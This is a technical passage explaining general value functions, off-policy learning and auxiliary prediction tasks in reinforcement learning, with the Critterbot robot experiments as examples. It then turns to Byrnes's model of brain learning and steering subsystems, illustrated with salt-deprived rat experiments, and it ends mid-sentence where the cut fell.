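Splitting a reward gives an agent a few value functions, one for each thing its designer wants. An agent can also learn to predict signals that nobody wants to increase or decrease, such as the number of steps to the nearest wall. A robot can learn thousands of these predictions while doing something else.

### The four parts of a prediction

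Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, specify a general value function (GVF) with four functions. The policy π is the way of acting that the prediction assumes. The cumulant c is the signal to add up. The termination function γ gives the probability, on arrival in each new state, that the sum continues. The terminal signal z is a final amount that counts only when the sum stops. The GVF is the expected total:

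q(s, a) = E(Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, then follow π)

Gₜ = c(Sₜ₊₁) + c(Sₜ₊₂) + … + c(S_T) + z(S_T)

Here T is the step at which the sum stops. A constant γ of 0.9 means a 10% chance of stopping at each step, so the prediction covers about ten steps on average. The expected sum is the same as with discounting by 0.9, but γ can now vary from state to state. The agent keeps acting after the sum stops. The sum can also continue after the agent's task ends. For example, a runner's spouse may want to predict when the runner will be home for dinner, which depends on what happens after the race as well.

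An ordinary value function is a GVF whose cumulant is the reward and whose policy is the agent's own. Successor features are GVFs whose cumulants are the features of a reward. The table gives other examples.

| Prediction | Policy | Cumulant | The sum stops | Terminal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until an obstacle | Always drive forward | 1 | When the front sensor detects something close | 0 |
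| Moves left in a game | The player's own | 1 | When the game ends | 0 |
| Brightness at the end of a wall | Follow the wall | 0 | When the wall ends | Light reading |
| Energy used in the next two seconds or so, or before reaching a lamp if that is sooner | The robot's own | Motor power | At random, after about two seconds on average, or usually at the lamp if the robot gets there first | 0 |

To learn a GVF, the agent calculates a prediction error after each step and adds a fraction of it to the old estimate:

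δ = c(S′) + (1 − γ(S′))z(S′) + γ(S′)q(S′, A′) − q(S, A)

q(S, A) ← q(S, A) + αδ

S′ is the new state and A′ is the action that π would take there. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, spending one step in each of three zones (far, middle and near). The cumulant is 1, the terminal signal is 0, and γ is 1 everywhere except at the wall, where it is 0. With a step size of 0.5 and all estimates starting at zero, each error on the first drive is 1, so every estimate rises to 0.5. On the second drive, the error is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 for the middle zone and 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the near zone.

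| | Far | Middle | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| After drive 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After drive 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| After drive 3 | 1.5 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| True number of steps | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A GVF only predicts a signal. A robot that predicts it will hit a wall in three steps has no reason, from that prediction alone, to brake or speed up. Modayil, White and colleagues (2012), in *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, stress that the robot doesn't try to maximise the signals it predicts. This is the main difference from a vector-valued reward, where adding a component changes which policies count as good.

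Sutton and colleagues' Horde also includes control demons, whose policy is to choose the action with the highest prediction. A control demon for a light sensor learns how to reach bright places, but the robot moves towards the light only if that demon's policy controls its wheels.

### Learning about one policy while following another

A robot can follow only one policy at a time, but its designers may want predictions about hundreds. The behaviour policy is the one the robot follows, and a target policy is one that a prediction is about. Off-policy learning means learning about a target policy while following a different behaviour policy.

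One difficulty is that relevant experience comes in fragments. If a robot picks at random between driving forward, turning left and turning right, it will drive forward five times in a row only once in 243 attempts. Temporal-difference learning can use a single matching step, because the estimate for the next state stands in for everything that would follow. To correct for the mismatch, the learner multiplies its eligibility trace by the ratio

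ρ = π(a | s) / b(a | s)

where b is the behaviour policy. For the prediction about always driving forward, ρ is 3 when the robot drives forward and 0 when it turns. The products of these ratios can become very large over several steps, which makes learning noisy.

The other difficulty is that the estimates may grow without limit. A robot has too many possible sensor readings to keep a table of states, so it describes its situation with features and calculates each prediction as a weighted sum of them. One weight then affects the predictions in many states. Sutton and Barto's textbook gives a minimal example, with a single weight θ and two states whose predictions are θ and 2θ. Suppose that the first state leads to the second, the cumulant is always 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The correct value of θ is 0, but it starts at 10. The error on leaving the first state is

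δ = 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8

so θ rises to 10.8. This also raises the prediction for the second state to 21.6, which makes the next error larger still. In on-policy learning, the robot would also learn when it left the second state, and that update would bring θ down by more than it had risen. But if the robot always does something there that the target policy never would, ρ is 0 and the update never happens.

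Gradient temporal-difference methods, which Sutton, Hamid Maei and others developed shortly before Horde, take account of the fact that changing θ moves both predictions. They keep a second set of weights, h, that learns to predict the error itself. In the example, h approaches 8, and the update becomes

θ ← θ + α(δ − γ × h × 2) = 10 + 0.1 × (8 − 14.4) = 9.36

The 2 is the second state's feature value. If h matches the error exactly, each update changes θ by −α(2γ − 1)²θ, which always moves it towards 0. The method keeps two weights for each feature instead of one, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of features. Its convergence guarantee still requires suitable step sizes.

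Many later projects learned GVFs with older algorithms such as Q-learning instead of these methods. Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues note this in *Prediction in Intelligence* when introducing their comparison of off-policy algorithms on robots.

### Experiments on the Critterbot

In Horde, each GVF has its own small learner, called a demon, and all the demons learn at once from the same experience. Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a three-wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields, nearby objects and the state of its own motors.

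The first experiment ran the wall example on a real robot. The robot repeatedly drove forward, reversed and rested, while one demon predicted the number of 30-millisecond steps until it reached an obstacle. The predictions closely matched the actual times. A second demon predicted how long a spinning wheel would take to stop. Its predictions adjusted when the researchers lifted the robot off the carpet, and again when they later put it on a wooden floor.

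The third experiment tested off-policy learning. For 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each, the robot randomly spun left, spun right or stopped, while eight control demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight learned nearly optimal policies, although the robot had never followed any of them during learning. When one demon controlled the robot and learned from its own behaviour, it needed about 25,000 steps. Training the eight one after another would therefore have taken about 200,000 steps, twice as long.

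In the last experiment, the robot wandered randomly around a pen for 8.5 hours. A control demon learned from the recording how to maximise the reading of the front light sensor. When the researchers put the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from a lamp, it usually turned at once and drove to the light.

Sutton and colleagues had run thousands of demons on laptops, but these experiments measured the accuracy of at most eight at a time, and each experiment used its own features and settings. *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) showed that one set of features and settings was enough for 2,160 predictions. Psychologists use "nexting" to mean the way people constantly predict what they are about to sense, such as the next note of a melody.

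The Critterbot followed the walls of its pen, completing a lap about every 40 seconds. It predicted all 53 of its sensor readings and 487 of its 6,065 internal features, each at four timescales from 0.1 to 8 seconds. A laptop updated every prediction in 55 milliseconds, well within the robot's 100-millisecond cycle. Most of the improvement in the predictions came in the first half hour. The researchers later used the complete recording to calculate the best 8-second predictions for a light sensor that the same features could have produced. By the end of the run, after 3 hours and 20 minutes, the robot's predictions nearly matched them.

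All 2,160 predictions were about the policy that the robot was following. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012), White, Modayil and Sutton used off-policy learning to make many predictions about other policies. They chose five target policies, such as always reversing or always turning clockwise, and predicted the 53 sensors at three timescales for each, for a total of 795 predictions. The robot acted mostly at random, and a laptop completed each round of learning in 45 milliseconds.

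To measure accuracy, White and colleagues interrupted the robot about every five seconds and made it follow one of the target policies for five seconds. They divided the average squared error by the variance of the outcomes, so a learner that always guessed the average outcome would score 1. By the end, the average score was below 1. None of the predictions diverged, although some had in earlier runs with other step sizes. None extended more than about half a second ahead.

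The tests took up half of the robot's 7.3 hours. Testing a prediction two seconds ahead would have taken more than 30 seconds, so testing 1,000 policies once each would have taken over eight hours. White and colleagues therefore developed an error measure that the robot could calculate as it learned. They used it to track 1,000 predictions, each about a different randomly generated policy, on a desktop computer that updated them all in 85 milliseconds. But this measure reflects only how well successive predictions agree with each other, as far as the features allow. It can fall to zero even when the predictions are inaccurate because the features leave out something important. The experiment therefore shows that the robot could learn about 1,000 policies at once, but is weaker evidence that it predicted their results well.

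### How a prediction can change behaviour

Sutton and colleagues acknowledged that *Horde* offered only suggestions about how to use all these predictions. Twelve years later, Kearney (2023) wrote in a doctoral thesis on GVFs that they had few applications. Researchers have tried several ways to connect predictions to action.

Predictions can become features of the agent's state. One demon might learn the probability that the robot will soon bump into something if it moves at random, which amounts to a concept of being near an obstacle. Another demon can use that probability to predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle when it reaches the end of a wall. The robot's main policy can also use the probability, and may learn to slow down when it is high.

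Predictions can also improve a neural network without influencing any particular decision. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known example, UNREAL, an agent trained to play video games and find its way through 3D mazes. In a maze where rewards are rare, a network that learns only from reward gets little training signal. UNREAL also divided the screen into a grid and learned, for each cell, which actions would change its pixels the most. It never used these extra policies to act, but they shared most of their network with the main policy, so what the network learned about walls and movement while learning to control pixels could also help it find rewards.

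The training combined several objectives in a weighted sum:

total loss = L(main task) + w₁L(value replay) + w₂L(pixel control) + w₃L(reward prediction)

In the reward-prediction task, the agent predicted the next reward from three recent frames, using samples in which half of the outcomes were rewarding. On the mazes, UNREAL averaged 87% of expert human performance, compared with 54% for the same agent without the additions, and learned about ten times faster. The additions included value replay, which gave the agent extra practice on old experience, so these results don't show how much the auxiliary predictions contributed. The tasks also competed for the shared network, so each needed a weight.

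Third, a predicted signal can be the goal of a sub-policy that the agent switches on when useful, as with the light-seeking demon.

Finally, a prediction can trigger a fixed response. Joseph Modayil and Sutton called this Pavlovian control in 2014, after Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate before their food arrived. In *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) describe the rule as a threshold. The agent responds if the event is already happening or if its predicted value exceeds a limit τ. Learning changes only the timing of the response. Modayil and Sutton used the rule on a robot with limited sensors, which could otherwise have reacted only after hitting something. It learned to predict collisions and took evasive action before its motors came under strain.

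This needs neither a reward nor trial and error with the response, so it can work as soon as the prediction is good enough. Pilarski and colleagues extended it to pairs of agents. In their experiments, one agent learned to predict a recurring hazard and sent an on-or-off signal when its prediction crossed a threshold. Its partner, either another program or a person in virtual reality, had to learn how to respond to the signal while collecting rewards.

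However, the response may be wrong for the situation. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) discusses how such responses can work against an animal's interests. Pigeons, for example, will peck at a light that signals food even when every peck cancels the food. A robot that always reverses when it expects a collision may likewise back away from its charging station.

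### Predicting sickness hours ahead

A GVF could use a signal of sickness as its cumulant. When an animal saw a berry, the GVF would predict how much sickness would follow, and a high value could trigger a fixed response such as spitting the berry out. But the animal would still have to learn the prediction, and the delay between the meal and the illness would be as much of a problem as it was for reward.

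Four hours is 1,800 times the Critterbot's longest timescale of 8 seconds. The robot's designers could have set γ closer to 1, but a longer horizon doesn't identify which event caused the outcome. Steadily fading traces would still assign more credit to a recent noise than to the berry. The Critterbot also passed its lamp up to 300 times in one run, whereas a rat often has to learn from a single illness.

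A separate sickness predictor can have its own step sizes, which makes it easy to build in a bias towards attributing illness to tastes. Steven Byrnes's thought assessors could have such a bias too, but like any other predictor, they need some record of the meal when the illness starts.

One possible record is a feature that switches on when the animal tastes something new and stays on for the rest of the day. The taste would still be part of the animal's state when it fell ill, and a single update could change that feature's weight. But if the animal kept a similar feature for every sound, place and movement, the update would change their weights too. This works only if something limits what the animal remembers, or what it can associate with sickness.

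### Letting the agent choose what to predict

In all the experiments so far, people chose the cumulants. The Critterbot's designers could have it predict every sensor, but an agent with a camera has far more signals than it can use, and some predictions won't help with its main task.

Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, developed a way for an agent to find useful predictions itself. One network chooses actions for the main task and learns the GVFs. A second, the question network, produces the cumulants and, in some experiments, the discount rates. It calculates each cumulant from the observations of the next few steps, so the agent has to wait before it can learn from that cumulant. The wait doesn't slow the agent's decisions, because the agent uses the question network only in training.

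The agent first keeps the question network fixed and makes several updates to the main network, learning both the main task and the current GVFs. It then calculates how the main task's loss over those updates would have changed if the cumulants had been slightly different, and adjusts the question network to reduce that loss:

η ← η − α∇ Σₖ L(main task after update k)

Here η is the set of weights in the question network, and ∇ is the slope of the sum with respect to those weights. Researchers call this slope a meta-gradient because calculating it involves differentiating through the learning process. Earlier methods used only the effect of the next update. Veeriah and colleagues found that they had to follow several updates to discover useful cumulants, which meant keeping a copy of the main network's weights for each update.

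In the strictest test, only the GVFs, and not errors on the main task, could train the part of the network that processes observations. The agent could still learn the main task, and the discovered GVFs worked better than popular hand-designed auxiliary tasks, such as predicting the next reward or controlling pixels. On Atari games, adding discovered GVFs to the usual training helped the agent learn from less data. Each result was an average of only three runs. The method also selects predictions for their usefulness to one main task, so an agent later given a different task might need different ones.

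*Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) applies this approach to financial markets, where it is particularly hard to judge in advance how useful a prediction will be.

*Subjective functions* (2025) concerns a related choice, which goal an agent should practise next. An agent that chose the goal with the highest value would keep returning to the nearest one it could already reach. The paper proposes choosing by expected prediction error, which is a GVF whose cumulant is the TD error of another value function. If V is the current estimate for a goal, the intermediate estimates in the sum cancel out:

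E(δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …) = v(s) − V(s)

The result is the amount by which the estimate V falls short of the true value v. Suppose an agent correctly values one goal at 10 and values another at 2 when its true value is 8. The expected prediction errors are 0 and 6, so the agent practises the second. Once it has learned the correct value, the difference disappears and the agent moves on. The hard part is estimating this difference beforehand, since an agent that could do so perfectly could add it to V to get v.

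### The Alberta Plan and OaK

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out twelve steps towards an agent that learns continually from ordinary experience. The agent learns GVFs in the third step, before it learns to control anything. The reward remains a scalar throughout, and the predictions are meant to help the agent maximise it.

Later in the plan, the choice of cumulant narrows. The agent ranks the features of its state by usefulness and turns each of the best into a subtask. Each subtask's cumulant is the ordinary reward, and the feature affects only the terminal signal. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 10 for ending a subtask beside its charger. A clear route loses 4 in reward, for a total of 6, while a shorter route through mud loses 12, for a total of −2, so the robot avoids the mud. A control demon that maximised only its reading of the charger's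 beacon would ignore the reward lost in the mud.

For each subtask, the agent learns an option, a policy with a rule for when to stop. It then learns a model of where the option leads and how much reward it collects on the way, and uses the model to plan. In the eleventh step, Oak, the agent also deletes any model that never helps with planning, along with its option and subtask, and tries a new feature in their place.

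Sutton has since made this step the centre of a proposal called OaK, for "options and knowledge". *The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025), an abstract for one of his talks, adds that every learned weight should have its own step size, which the agent also learns. Sutton argued in a lecture at MIT that the world is too complex for designers to build in the right abstractions, so an agent must find them as it runs (The Tech, 2026). In July 2026, he left the company Keen to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026).

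The Critterbot experiments are evidence that an agent can learn many predictions with little computation, and Veeriah's results are evidence that it can find useful ones. OaK also depends on the agent repeatedly turning features into subtasks, models and better features without a designer's help. The Alberta Plan describes its last steps as the least concrete.

### World models and stored predictions

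An agent with a good model of the world might not need stored predictions. To find out how soon it would hit a wall, it could simulate driving forward and count the steps. It could use the same model to answer questions nobody had thought of in advance, including ones about new policies. It would also adapt more efficiently. When the Critterbot moved from carpet to wood, its stopping-time demon had to learn from new stops. An agent whose model had a single estimate of friction could update every prediction that depends on friction by correcting that estimate.

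This objection is strong for some of the Critterbot's predictions. The 2,160 nexting predictions all concerned one policy, so a single set of simulations could have produced them all. But each of the 1,000 policies in the 2012 study would have needed its own set. Simulating 20 steps for each policy takes 20,000 model steps every tenth of a second, and more if the outcomes are uncertain and the agent has to average several simulations. Looking up a stored prediction takes only one weighted sum. The Alberta Plan therefore has the agent update its value functions at every step and plan in the background when there is time.

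Simulations can also accumulate errors. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, only 45% of 80-step simulations (8 seconds on the Critterbot) will contain no mistake. A GVF learns the 8-second total directly from experience, although it also has errors when the features are poor or when it learns from other inaccurate estimates.

World models can themselves consist of stored predictions. In lecture notes from McGill University (2024), the model of an option has two parts, the expected reward while the option runs and the probability of ending in each state. Both are predictions about a policy, and an agent can chain them together without simulating the steps in between. Suppose that going to a door uses 5 units of battery on average and succeeds 90% of the time. Continuing to the charger uses 3 units from the door, or 8 if the robot has ended up elsewhere.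 The whole trip uses

5 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 8.5 units

An agent still has to decide which predictions to store. A prediction it needs many times a second, such as the time to a collision, is worth keeping up to date. For a question that comes up once a year, running the model when needed takes less computation than maintaining a stored prediction.

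## Innate signals that train particular associations

Evolution may have determined which signals an animal learns to predict, as the Critterbot's designers did for their robot. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, proposed that the brain's many cost functions differ between regions and change as an animal develops.

Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, but these come too late to serve as training signals. Marblestone points out in Asterisk that an animal learning only from them would die or fail to find a mate before it learned anything useful. Evolution could instead supply earlier signals, such as a reward for play or, in beavers, for picking up sticks.

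An innate signal can also train perception. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how infants might learn to recognise hands. The simulated infant starts with a detector for events in which one object sets another in motion. The object responsible is often a hand, so the detector can label examples of hands without any innate information about what a hand looks like. People tend to look at their hands while using them, so once the infant recognises hands, it can learn which way people are looking with the help of those hands and an innate face detector.

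### The learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed the most detailed version of this idea. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, he estimated that the learning subsystem makes up as much as 96% of the human brain by volume.

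Byrnes holds that the learning subsystem learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones. It can still have an elaborate innate structure, just as an untrained neural network has an architecture, and innate wiring can determine which kinds of information come together in which region. He compares it to memory, which is useful even though it is empty at birth. He also notes that the brain can store roughly 10,000 times as much information as the genome contains. This suggests that most of what the brain stores is learned, but doesn't rule out a small and important innate part.

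The steering subsystem contains innate reactions and generates the signals that train the learning subsystem. It needs its own sensory processing to do this from birth. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, can detect movement, faces and threats before the cortex finishes processing the scene.

### Learning to flinch

The simplest learned circuit in Byrnes's account is the short-term predictor, which learns to anticipate an innate signal by a fraction of a second. Suppose a golfer often gets hit in the face half a second after someone shouts "Fore!". When the blow lands, an innate circuit makes the golfer flinch and sends a supervisory signal to the predictor. The predictor then strengthens its connections from whichever neurons were active about 0.3 seconds earlier, including those that respond to the shout. Eventually the shout alone triggers the flinch, in time to protect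 the golfer's face.

A simple rule that does this is

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Δwᵢ = α(y − p)xᵢ

Here p is the predictor's output, xᵢ is the activity of input i and y is the supervisory signal that arrives 0.3 seconds later. In this example, y is 1 for a blow and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5. If a bird happens to be singing when the golfer hears the first shout, the blow raises the weights of both the shout and the birdsong from 0 to 0.5. Later the bird sings and no blow follows, so the weight of the birdsong falls to 0.25. After another shout and blow without the bird, the weight of the shout rises to 0.75. The predictor can therefore receive many irrelevant inputs and gradually learn to ignore them.

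Evolution could also have hardwired the flinch, for example by connecting it to a detector for rapidly growing shapes. A hardwired flinch works before the animal is first hit, while a learned one can respond to cues that no ancestor encountered, such as a particular cave with a low ceiling. Byrnes expects brains to use both.

Supervisory signals can train an output only if an innate circuit can determine afterwards what the right output would have been. When a mathematician's proof fails, no circuit in the brain can supply the step that would have worked. Byrnes therefore thinks that animals need trial and error for much of what they do, and that supervisory signals can't replace reward there.

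### Predicting minutes ahead

Flinching requires only a fraction of a second's notice, but an animal digests food faster if it starts producing enzymes several minutes before a meal. Byrnes builds a long-term predictor by connecting a short-term predictor's output back to its supervisory input. Most of the time, an innate circuit produces the amount of enzymes the predictor outputs and returns that same value as the supervisory signal. The circuit overrides the predictor with a higher value if the animal starts eating without enough enzymes, or a lower value if enzymes have been flowing for a long time and no food has arrived.

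Let Pₜ be the predictor's output and Rₜ the value sent during an override. The prediction error is then

Rₜ − Pₜ₋₁ during an override

Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁ at other times

The second line is the TD error with no reward and no discounting. In general value function terms, the cumulant is zero, the sum stops at the next override, and the terminal signal is the override's value. The circuit therefore learns to predict that value, however far away the override is.

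Byrnes thinks the brain's main value function also works roughly this way, whereas a standard value function predicts the sum of all future rewards. Suppose a stubbed toe produces a signal of −5 every second. Without discounting, the sum is −100 if the pain lasts 20 seconds and −200 if it lasts 40. Byrnes's version predicts the next override, which is −5 in both cases. As support, he says that he doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and soon forgets which was which. This is weak evidence, because people may predict pain differently from how they remember it, and Byrnes notes that a sum with a more complicated reward could give the same results.

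Byrnes also uses the model to explain how the psychiatrist David Burns lost his fear of heights as a schoolboy. Burns's drama teacher had him stand at the top of a tall ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished for good. In Byrnes's account, the fear predictor kept receiving the same inputs and getting its own output back, so there was no error to learn from. Eventually an innate circuit calmed the body because nothing had happened for so long. This override produced an error, from which the predictor learned that heights were safe.

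If each time step lasts 0.3 seconds, ordinary TD learning might need nearly ten million holidays before someone could plan one a month ahead. Byrnes answers that some ideas last much longer than a time step. The idea of getting lunch is active on the bus to the restaurant and again at the first bite. A single override can strengthen the connection from this idea to the enzyme predictor, so next time the enzymes start to flow on the bus.

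That doesn't explain how rats learn from delayed illness. A rat that falls ill hours after a meal has probably stopped thinking about the food, so something else has to bring back the memory.

### How a fixed circuit can respond to learned ideas

Byrnes proposes that the brain has hundreds or perhaps thousands of thought assessors, each predicting one signal of the steering subsystem. One might predict crying and another the taste of salt. Their inputs include the animal's memories, plans and expectations as well as what it sees and hears. He places most of the assessors in the striatum and neighbouring regions, including part of the amygdala.

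The thought assessors connect innate reactions to learned concepts. Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist may feel ashamed, but the genome can't directly connect a shame circuit to the neurons that represent "scientist", because people learn that concept and the neurons involved will differ from one brain to another. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the general difficulty of connecting symbols to what they refer to.

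A thought assessor can learn by trial and error which neurons to use. The assessor for crying, for example, starts with connections from many neurons in the cortex and keeps the connections from neurons that tend to be active before tears. After enough experience, the thought of kittens shivering in the rain may activate it. The steering subsystem receives only a number on the line for crying, and the genome can specify what to do with that number, so the subsystem doesn't have to represent kittens or rain.

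Marblestone describes how the same process might extend laughter to new situations. Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit triggers laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as when a baby plays peekaboo. A thought assessor could learn which other situations have this combination, so an adult might laugh at an awkward remark.

Byrnes distinguishes between generalisation downstream and upstream of the reward. Suppose an innate circuit frightens Ned, the camper, and generates a negative reward whenever he sees a spider. His value function may learn that tents and camping trips are bad because they lead to such rewards. This is downstream generalisation, because what Ned has learned changes his plans but not what triggers the reward. If he loses sight of the spider, the circuit has nothing to respond to.

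Now suppose a thought assessor has learned to predict the fright. It also responds when Ned knows the spider is somewhere in his sleeping bag. Its output feeds into the innate circuit, which frightens him again and generates another negative reward. This is upstream generalisation, because learning has changed the conditions that produce the reward. As a result, closing his eyes is a much less effective way to avoid the punishment.

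### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The best-known experiment that such a theory has to explain is in Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They trained 12 rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube squirted water into the rat's mouth that was 9% salt, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

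After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that produce the hormonal signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing had never had any effect. None of them had yet tasted concentrated salt while salt-deficient.

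The rats approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers. Towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, most of the rats also made the licking movements that rats make when they taste something pleasant. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, they found the salt lever partly repulsive again.

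Robinson and Berridge also measured a protein that marks recent activity in the brains of other rats. Several regions involved in motivation were more active in salt-deprived rats that saw the lever than in salt-deprived rats that did not. A general increase in drive would not explain this difference.

A learner that stored only the lever's past value could not have behaved this way. The lever had always led to something disgusting, so its stored value would have stayed negative until the rat tasted salt while in its new condition. The rats must have stored something more specific than how bad the lever was.

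### Rats that had to learn what sugar water was for

Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) compares the Dead Sea salt experiment with earlier experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which rats failed a test that looks similar. Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain. Sugar water would have been more useful to a thirsty rat, but the rats did not press the lever more often than they pulled the chain.

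Other rats had received pellets and sugar water beforehand, in sessions without the lever or chain. Those that had been thirsty in these sessions later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, but those that had been hungry did not. The rats apparently had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it was especially satisfying then. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) describes similar results with food. Rats that learned to press a lever for food when hungry did not immediately press less when full, and rats trained when full did not immediately press more when hungry.

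Byrnes explains the difference by describing two ways a change in the body can alter what an animal wants. One is through the valence assessor, his name for the thought assessor that acts as the value function. Its inputs include feelings such as thirst, so it can learn from experience that drinking sugar water is good when the animal is thirsty. The other is through the steering subsystem, which can respond differently to the same prediction. In his account, the salt lever always activated an assessor that predicted the taste of salt. When the rats became short of salt, an innate circuit responded to that prediction with a positive signal, without new learning.

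The thirsty rats would have needed an assessor to predict drinking when they thought about pressing the lever. Byrnes suggests that the assessor didn't respond because the drink was too far off. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salty water arrived as soon as it retracted, but Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press the lever, walk to where the liquid came out and open a flap. Byrnes proposes that predictions of specific bodily events weaken rapidly with delay and distraction, while the valence assessor's predictions weaken much more slowly.

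Balleine's first study contains good evidence for this. Balleine trained some rats to press a lever when they were hungry and tested them when they were full. They still pressed it often but seldom went to the food tray. Other rats, trained when full and tested when hungry, pressed slowly but often went to the tray. The change in hunger immediately affected how often the rats opened the tray's flap, the last action before eating, but not how often they pressed the lever. Later experiments confirmed that experience in the new state mattered more for actions further from the outcome.

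Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt sick only when he got close to the stalls, and gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth. According to Byrnes, the valence assessor's output for watermelon was still positive, and the nausea assessor responded only when the fruit was near. In January 2026, Byrnes added that this account was oversimplified, because once Dickinson had gagged, even the thought of watermelon would probably have made him feel sick.

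A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues at first seems to contradict the explanation. They trained rats in a cage where one door led to salty water and another to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the door to the salty water, and for others it opened the door to the plain water. The remaining door opened by itself. When the researchers later disconnected the lever and made the rats short of salt, both groups pressed it more, and equally often, even though it had given one group only plain water. Byrnes suggests that the rats had come to associate the cage itself with salt. This would have made them generally eager to do something, and the lever was an obvious thing to press.

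Delay may be only part of the explanation. Rats given weaker sugar water did not need to taste it while thirsty, possibly because it tasted enough like ordinary water, which they had often drunk when thirsty. The salt-deprived rats might also have generalised from experience, if they had occasionally been slightly short of salt and eaten slightly salty food. Byrnes thinks this is less likely but can't rule it out.

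### Stored values and planning as alternatives

The salt result does not require thought assessors. Robinson and Berridge explain it with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which the state of the body changes a cue's learned value when the animal meets the cue again:

Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is what the animal has learned about the cue, and κ represents its present need. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −3 and nothing of value follows it. If salt deprivation raises κ to 150, log κ is about 5 and the lever's value becomes about +2.

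But adding 5 to every cue would also make the sugar lever more attractive and give the third lever a value of +5, whereas the rats' behaviour towards both stayed about the same. The need for salt must therefore act only on cues for salt, so the animal has to store what each cue predicts. Millidge and colleagues' reward bases could do this with a separate value for salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* similarly models salt as attractive or aversive depending on the body's sodium balance.

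Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats used a model of the world. Such a model could record that the lever leads to an intensely salty taste, separately from how bad that taste used to be. But if an ordinary planner looked up the value of intense saltiness in memory, it would find only disgusting experiences. The brain must have combined the expected taste with the current need to calculate a value it had never experienced.

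The model can be simple. Dayan and Berridge revive Pavlov's suggestion that a cue can activate some of the same sensory regions as the outcome it predicts. The sight of the lever might activate part of the brain's response to salt, and circuits that make real salt attractive to a salt-deprived rat could then respond to the lever as well. This is close to Byrnes's account, in which a learned prediction of salt also reaches a mechanism that is sensitive to the body's needs.

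Thought assessors let the brain evaluate an imagined situation without running its full reward calculation on it. Imagining salt activates the salt assessor, and the real circuit responds to the assessor's output under the body's present conditions. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), an essay he has since marked as deprecated, Byrnes considered a more powerful planner that could apply the true reward function to imaginary situations and immediately detect that salt had become valuable. He could not see how the brain would do this, because its reward calculation draws on thousands of pain receptors, circulating hormones and several brain regions.

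The experiments show that rats can combine a specific prediction with a new bodily need, but not how the brain learned or stored the prediction. The effect of distance doesn't settle the question either. Dayan and Berridge also note that changing an outcome's value affects nearby cues and actions more than distant ones. Byrnes himself considers such experiments hard to interpret, and thinks researchers can learn more by tracing connections between brain regions, or by stimulating or destroying particular neurons and observing what the animal does.

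### Many signals and one final score

Byrnes holds that an animal needs a single valuation to compare unlike things, even if its brain has many supervisory signals. The steering subsystem combines the thought assessors' predictions with information about the body to produce one number, the valence, which represents how good the current thought or plan is overall.

The need for one number is easier to see if plans come to mind one at a time, as Byrnes believes they do. Someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café. If the second idea has a higher valence, it persists and starts to control behaviour. If its valence is lower, it fades and the first idea may return.

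Byrnes doesn't specify how the brain calculates valence, but a simple rule might be

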